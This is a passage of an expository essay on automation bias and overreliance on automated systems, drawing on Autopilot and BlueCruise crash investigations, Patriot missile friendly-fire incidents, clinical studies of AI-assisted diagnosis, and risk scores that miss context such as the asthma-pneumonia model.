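In March 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California. The car entered the paved wedge between a highway and an exit, accelerated, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who was playing a game on his phone, did not react and was killed. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement had made it easier for him to become complacent.

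The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled Williston. A lorry crossed in front of a Model 3, neither the car nor its driver responded, and the driver died. He had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Ten seconds was too short for the hands-on-wheel alerts to work or for him to grow complacent on that trip, so any complacency probably came from earlier trips. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance. This time it also criticised Tesla for allowing Autopilot on roads the company had not designed it for, and the US road-safety regulator for failing to check that carmakers had adequate safeguards.

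The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and they caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

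NHTSA concluded that Autopilot allowed drivers to do too much while monitoring their attention too little. The crash counts show a recurring pattern in the individual reports, but determining whether Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving would require comparable mileage data for both.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls through a software update. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update was sufficient. Electrek reports that a separate investigation into how Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility has since become an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles.

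### A camera that watches the driver

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking, which should solve the problem with Tesla's steering-wheel sensor. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the warnings grow more urgent, and eventually the car slows down.

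At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count towards an alert, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without receiving one.

The driver in the San Antonio crash did something similar. On the evening of 24 February 2024, he was following directions to a charging station when his Mustang Mach-E approached a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds at his speed. BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB recovered the sequence of his glances in the last five seconds, and the distances are calculated from his speed of 74.7 mph.

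| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

Throughout those five seconds, Ford's software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each of his glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays recommend. But he had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

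The second alert came when the Honda was about 267 metres away. With hard braking on a dry road, a car at that speed needs about 57 metres to stop, plus about 67 metres if the driver takes two seconds to react. If the alert had made him look back at the road and keep watching it, he would have had time to stop, even allowing for how hard it is to tell at night that a car ahead is stationary. A driver ahead of him had already swerved around the Honda.

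The car did not brake either, although its emergency braking was on. The module that should have stored what the sensors detected recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance and disengagement from driving. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there.

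Eight days later, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E with BlueCruise on at about 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E struck the Elantra and killed both men, one standing on the road and the other getting out of his car. Because the road curved, the stopped cars were in view for only about five seconds at her speed, compared with almost eight at the speed limit.

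The car's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to act on it.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she had received an alert for looking away. In the final five seconds, the camera classed her as looking through the windscreen, but its one photograph showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a man sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. Each time, the software recorded that he was looking at the road.

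The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. It found that the probable cause was alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to combine its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise in a way that would have prevented her from driving that fast.

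The finding of overreliance is better supported in San Antonio, where investigators had a record of the driver's gaze, his own account of using the screen and no sign that he was intoxicated. In Philadelphia, they never interviewed the driver and inferred her dependence on the system from the earlier alert and the way she held the phone. She was so drunk and driving so fast that she could well have hit the stopped cars without automation. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the court had not yet set a trial date.

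### What investigators asked for

At a hearing on 31 March 2026 the NTSB announced its findings on both Ford crashes, and its full report followed. The agency asked Ford to make the camera system add up short glances over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is operating, since drivers could switch it off, and to tighten the speed settings. Ford's speed-limiting function let drivers choose a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit, and they could use BlueCruise without it.

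The first request closely matches what the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, already requires for its top scores. Its standard calls for an alert after a driver looks away for three seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres. Cars must also detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch.

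The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring across the industry, standard data recording and automatic notification of manufacturers after a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either car without Ford's help. The NTSB had recommended data requirements in 2017, after the Williston crash, and judged NHTSA's response unacceptable. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned step towards such requirements. Thomas Chapman, an NTSB board member, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

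A rule NHTSA issued in 2024 addresses the braking failure. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. At that speed, the risk of serious or fatal injury is below 1%, compared with about 76% at 74 mph.

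Ford pointed out that investigators had found no defect and that one of the drivers was drunk, and it promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to Shepardson. He also reported that NHTSA had three pending investigations of BlueCruise. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of the system.

### Warnings, design and the Benavides verdict

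Carmakers answer that they warned drivers. Ford tells drivers in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times and that the system is only an aid. Both Ford drivers also received at least one alert in the half minute before they crashed. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in the partial automation crashes it had investigated earlier. By the carmakers' reasoning, a driver who knows the rule, hears the alert and looks away again is responsible for the crash.

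The same finding can also count against the carmakers. If the drivers already knew the system's limits, telling them again would probably not have helped. A warning does not make it easier to watch an empty road for an hour. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers using systems that required their hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average.

Design also seems to affect how much attention drivers pay. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, and the more comfortable owners did more non-driving activities. This is weak evidence by itself, because different makes may attract different kinds of driver. A comparison between generations of one carmaker's system is more persuasive, as drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with the later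 system, which could steer for longer without interruption. Other research found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the system, even though the car kept less precisely to the centre of its lane. These results don't excuse inattentive drivers, but they make it hard for carmakers to argue that their products played no part in the inattention.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to find his dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV belonging to Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Benavides Leon, who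 was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Angulo.

Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs were blaming the car although the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility from the start, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer replied that even the name "Autopilot" misled people. The judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to have been staged.

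In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB called it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The verdict carries more weight than an untested allegation because both sides presented evidence, but its division of legal responsibility does not measure how much Autopilot affected McGee's attention.

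Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July two business-friendly groups filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment and that the jury had held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that were not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

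## Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice that other evidence contradicts. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, even though other evidence showed a problem. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who doesn't correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded, although the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan.

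Errors of omission are hard to tell apart from complacency, because the person may not have been checking. But someone paying full attention can still make an error of commission. The radiologist described by Jovchevski and colleagues thought a lung nodule was probably not benign but deferred to her software. Telling her to concentrate harder would not have helped, because she had already noticed that the software disagreed with her.

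Complacency and automation bias also arise under different conditions. In the gauge-monitoring experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored the automation well when they had nothing else to do. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

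### Wrong advice in the cockpit and the clinic

Psychologists first studied automation bias in pilots. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of those who shut down the wrong engine with the automated checklist would also have done so with the traditional one.

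Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later compared people who flew a simulated task with and without a computerised aid. Although the aid was highly reliable, people monitored better without it. Those who had it missed events it did not flag, and followed its recommendations even when they contradicted gauges that were always right. Pairs were no better than individuals at responding to events the aid had missed. In another simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine obeyed it, although they insisted in interviews that they would not.

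Radiologists reacted in much the same way to wrong advice about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

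| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large but do not show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the wrong ones may have lowered scores by less than the gap. The experiment also can't predict error rates in a hospital, where the software would be real and probably wrong less often than in 12 cases out of 40.

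An experiment with pathologists produced a much smaller figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They moved their estimate from one side of 25% to the other in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The paper therefore gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 assessments include some in which the advice could not have misled anyone, so the rate among the rest must be higher.

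### Doctors given flawed advice by a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

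The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because the scores cover all six patients and the advice was flawed for only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors.

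The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so its result combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other research suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the two-step method of Schemmer and colleagues. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then answered them again after seeing an answer with cited sources from an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

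In 48 cases the doctor was right and the assistant wrong, and the doctor kept her answer in 31 of them (64.6%). When the doctor was wrong and the assistant right, she switched 64.3% of the time. Chanda and colleagues reasonably argue that this is not indiscriminate deference, but the doctor still gave up a correct answer in about a third of those 48 cases.

Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so someone already persuaded by an answer may have found its sources more convincing. The doctors whom the assistant misled were mostly following a clue that usually works. The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others.

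A better model would have given the doctors fewer wrong answers. The same retrieval method correctly answered 62.2% of open-ended questions drawn from recent case reports with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. The experiment does not show whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

There is less evidence from real consultations, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how the doctors would have treated a wrong assessment.

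Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

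### Why people defer

Psychologists have proposed several causes of automation bias, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that people save effort by relying on the system's answer instead of checking other information. Another is that they believe the machine is better at the job than they are. Skitka and colleagues found that when contrary evidence was easy to see, people who held this belief were much more likely to follow the computer's bad recommendations. When the evidence took work to find, the belief was only weakly related to errors, and attention and effort mattered more.

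That pattern makes sense, because a belief in the software's superiority could explain the radiologist who discounted her own view of the nodule but isn't needed to explain someone who never looks at the scan. Clinical research also supports the role of effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer when an output is harder to check.

People may also do less of a job when they share it, whether with a person or a machine. Pairs did no better than individuals, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly. The finding that people show less automation bias when held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions is more useful, because it suggests that the bias is not simply a limit on what they can perceive.

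Time pressure is the least straightforward cause of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias among pathologists stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. This was one experiment with no lives at stake, and the researchers analysed these results descriptively because they had too few cases left for their planned tests.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action rather than helping with the analysis. A person can act on a recommendation without first working out what is happening.

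### How far expertise protects

Expertise gives some protection against incorrect AI advice. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to read a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with incorrect AI more often than their seniors. But the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training.

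Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. One possible explanation is that experience with a task and experience with a reliable machine have opposite effects. Years of reading mammograms give a radiologist grounds to reject a bad suggestion, while years of flying with reliable instruments give a pilot reasons to stop looking for what the instruments miss. Training can add to either effect, and the US Army's training mostly gave its Patriot crews more reasons to rely on the system without checking it.

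### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to favour the automatic mode.

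Designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it anyway against Iraq's Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The mode's apparent success made the Army confident. Hawley warned colleagues in 1992 about relying on it, without effect, and by 2002 it was the default in official guidance, according to Kahn and colleagues.

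In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

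Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and because it did not reply to an identification signal. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for these missiles, which were broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.

Two identification checks could have prevented the shot, but neither worked. Coalition aircraft carried transponders that automatically answered radio signals used to identify friendly aircraft. The Tornado's encrypted reply did not work, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't display, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for a broken transponder. The battery could have asked for an unencrypted reply, but it had not loaded the codes.

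The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought this picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that if the crew had waited, the track would probably have been reclassified as the flight path changed.

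Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry concluded that this doctrine and training had contributed to the accident, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the identification failures, the battery's isolation and the planning of the aircraft's route. US Central Command emphasised the Tornado's faulty transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

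### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

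The interceptor was designed to find its target with its own seeker in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that he died instantly.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, since they had seen a ballistic missile track.

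### Whether the crews showed automation bias

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley applies the term "automation bias" to the operators. His report for the Army Research Laboratory followed a request from Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". Kahn and colleagues also describe the operators as biased towards the system. They say that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

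Automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person could have reached, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little. The lack of an identification reply was consistent with the software's classification, and the battery's isolation kept other evidence from the crew. They could have waited to see how the track developed, but if the symbol was correct, waiting would have let a missile hit them. Jovchevski and colleagues nevertheless cite the shootdowns as examples of automation bias because the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. Knowing that a display can be wrong is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a sign that this particular track was a friendly aircraft.

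The second shootdown fits the concept even less well. The tactical director misunderstood his own order, because returning the launchers to ready had a different effect in automatic mode. He did not accept a recommendation to fire. If the board was right that he then ignored good evidence that he should abort, that later failure could count as automation bias. The board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

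The Army overrelied on Patriot more clearly than its crews did, judged by what each could have known. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but Hawley found that this information did not reach training or battle procedures. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

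It also failed to account for how rare real threats were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only one for every 20,500 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. One of the two was the Tornado, the only target Patriot engaged as a supposed anti-radiation missile.

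The crews had good reason to trust Patriot against real ballistic missiles, but not to trust it to determine whether a track was a missile. The Defense Science Board found that largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, improving the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and repairing the identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. With more control but no more information, an operator would still have had only the symbol on the screen and an unanswered identification signal to judge by.

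### Iran Air Flight 655

Writers often cite Iran Air Flight 655 alongside the Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias. In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship carried the Navy's Aegis system, which had much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but the Navy kept people more involved. Several sailors helped identify each radar track, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

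According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly. Its data correctly showed the aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The argument doesn't depend on that identification, because a crew that had taken in the altitude data would have known that the aircraft was not diving towards them.

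If this account is right, the 290 deaths are not a case of automation bias, because the crew neither followed a wrong output nor missed something the system had failed to show. They would have done better to rely on Aegis more, so the error is closer to underreliance, though they seem to have misunderstood the data rather than deliberately rejected it. People who expect an attack can misread a correct display. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels and had been warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, the year before. A clearer display might have helped them, but training them to be more sceptical of Aegis would not have.

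People can also follow rules as crude as any in the software. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned sailors that identification equipment might malfunction, and told them to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they had to assume it was an enemy. A sailor who followed that instruction with a minute to decide would have treated the silent Tornado as hostile, as Patriot's software did.

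## Missing context in risk scores

A missile crew with a minute to decide can learn little beyond what is on the screen. Police officers and social workers who use risk scores usually have more time, and can often find out what a score leaves out by questioning a neighbour or visiting a home. But a reassuring score may make these checks seem unnecessary.

Missing context is information that matters to a decision but is absent from the data the system uses. Without it, a risk score can be calculated correctly and still be misleading. After a death, investigators have to separate what the score lacked from what officials could have found out or done anyway.

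### Five ways a fact can be absent

A risk score describes a case on the day of the assessment and stays the same until somebody enters new information, even if the facts have changed. Officials have similarly blamed outdated records for the missile strike on the school in Minab. Sometimes the event that prompts the assessment also changes the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports an objection from Spanish victims' organisations that going to the police is itself dangerous, because a violent partner may take it as a challenge. If they are right, a score based on the partner's behaviour before the police report is already out of date.

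The missing fact may also be recorded in a system that the score does not use. In Mie Prefecture, Japan, a nursery regularly weighed a small girl and recorded almost no weight gain in about a year. The office responsible for protecting her did not have those figures in its records, according to Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024), the report of the committee that reviewed her death.

A risk score can also lack context because nobody reported it. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain. She was too frightened and ashamed to tell police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally, so they repeatedly graded her as low-risk. After a lawyer helped her, her grade rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

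Sometimes a risk-scoring system has no field for a relevant fact. Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about a billion yen developing a tool to help officials decide whether to take a child into care. Officials had to fill in 91 items, but Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) report in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* that weight loss was not among them. The form also recorded whether a child had an injury, but not how severe it was.

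Past human action can hide a risk in the outcome data. If firefighters always reach one district within minutes, its fires do little damage. An analyst who looks only at the damage may conclude that the district is safe and recommend closing the fire station.

These gaps need different remedies. Officials can reassess a case, connect two databases, interview people more carefully or add a question to a form. None of this helps when past action has distorted the outcomes, because the records may already be complete, current and accurate.

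### Why a confidence figure cannot reveal the gap

Many systems attach a probability to their answers. That probability describes a group of cases, so a low figure may not warn a user when information is missing from a particular case. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, explains that a model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time across all the cases in which its confidence is 70%.

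Suppose a well-calibrated score gives each of 2,000 women a 5% risk of another attack, and 100 of them are in danger. The formula leaves out one fact, such as a threat made that morning, that is true of 40% of the women in danger and 5% of the others.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that morning | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |
| No threat | 60 | 1,805 | 3.2% |
| All women scored 5% | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% |

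The 5% is right for the 2,000 women as a whole but wrong for both those who received a threat and those who did not. They all get the same score because nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Training the model on more cases of the same kind would make the 5% a more precise average but would not separate the groups.

Gitau recommends that medical software leave ambiguous cases unclassified and pass them to an expert. This makes sense for a cell that looks halfway between two types, but a record that lacks a decisive fact may not look ambiguous. The software may classify it with high confidence because it resembles thousands of ordinary records. Likewise, a chatbot can give a confident answer to someone who has not mentioned a relevant illness.

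### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the most accurate models were never used on patients.

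One of the methods under test produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the data because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

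The model therefore estimated one probability, while doctors needed another:

- the model estimated *P*(death | asthma, usual care), the chance of death for asthma patients given the care they usually received;
- a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs *P*(death | asthma, sent home).

Suppose a hospital uses the score to decide who gets intensive care. In this invented example, 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care and 25% die when they stay at home, while the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. The model learns the 5% rate and classes asthma patients as low-risk, so the hospital sends the next 1,000 home. About 250 die instead of 50. If the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it will class asthma patients as high-risk, and the hospital will admit them again. Their death rate will fall back to 5%, and the next retraining will reproduce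 the original mistake.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Developers usually test a model on patients they kept out of the training data, but the patients with asthma in that group had received intensive care too. Treating asthma as protective would have made the predictions for them more accurate.

The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network had an 86% chance of rating a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts. The researchers still considered the neural networks too risky to try on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern, but they could not inspect the networks for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk if pregnant women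 had also received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, because they could change its weight by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model to 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. They designed it so that people could see and edit what each fact contributed to the score. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Examining the model also revealed that the heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

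A readable model helps only if its reader knows enough to recognize an odd pattern. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but a misleading pattern that sounds medically plausible could easily go unnoticed. How the model is used also matters. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

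### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

Few facts are that decisive, so an official also needs to know how far to move the score. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer most simply in odds:

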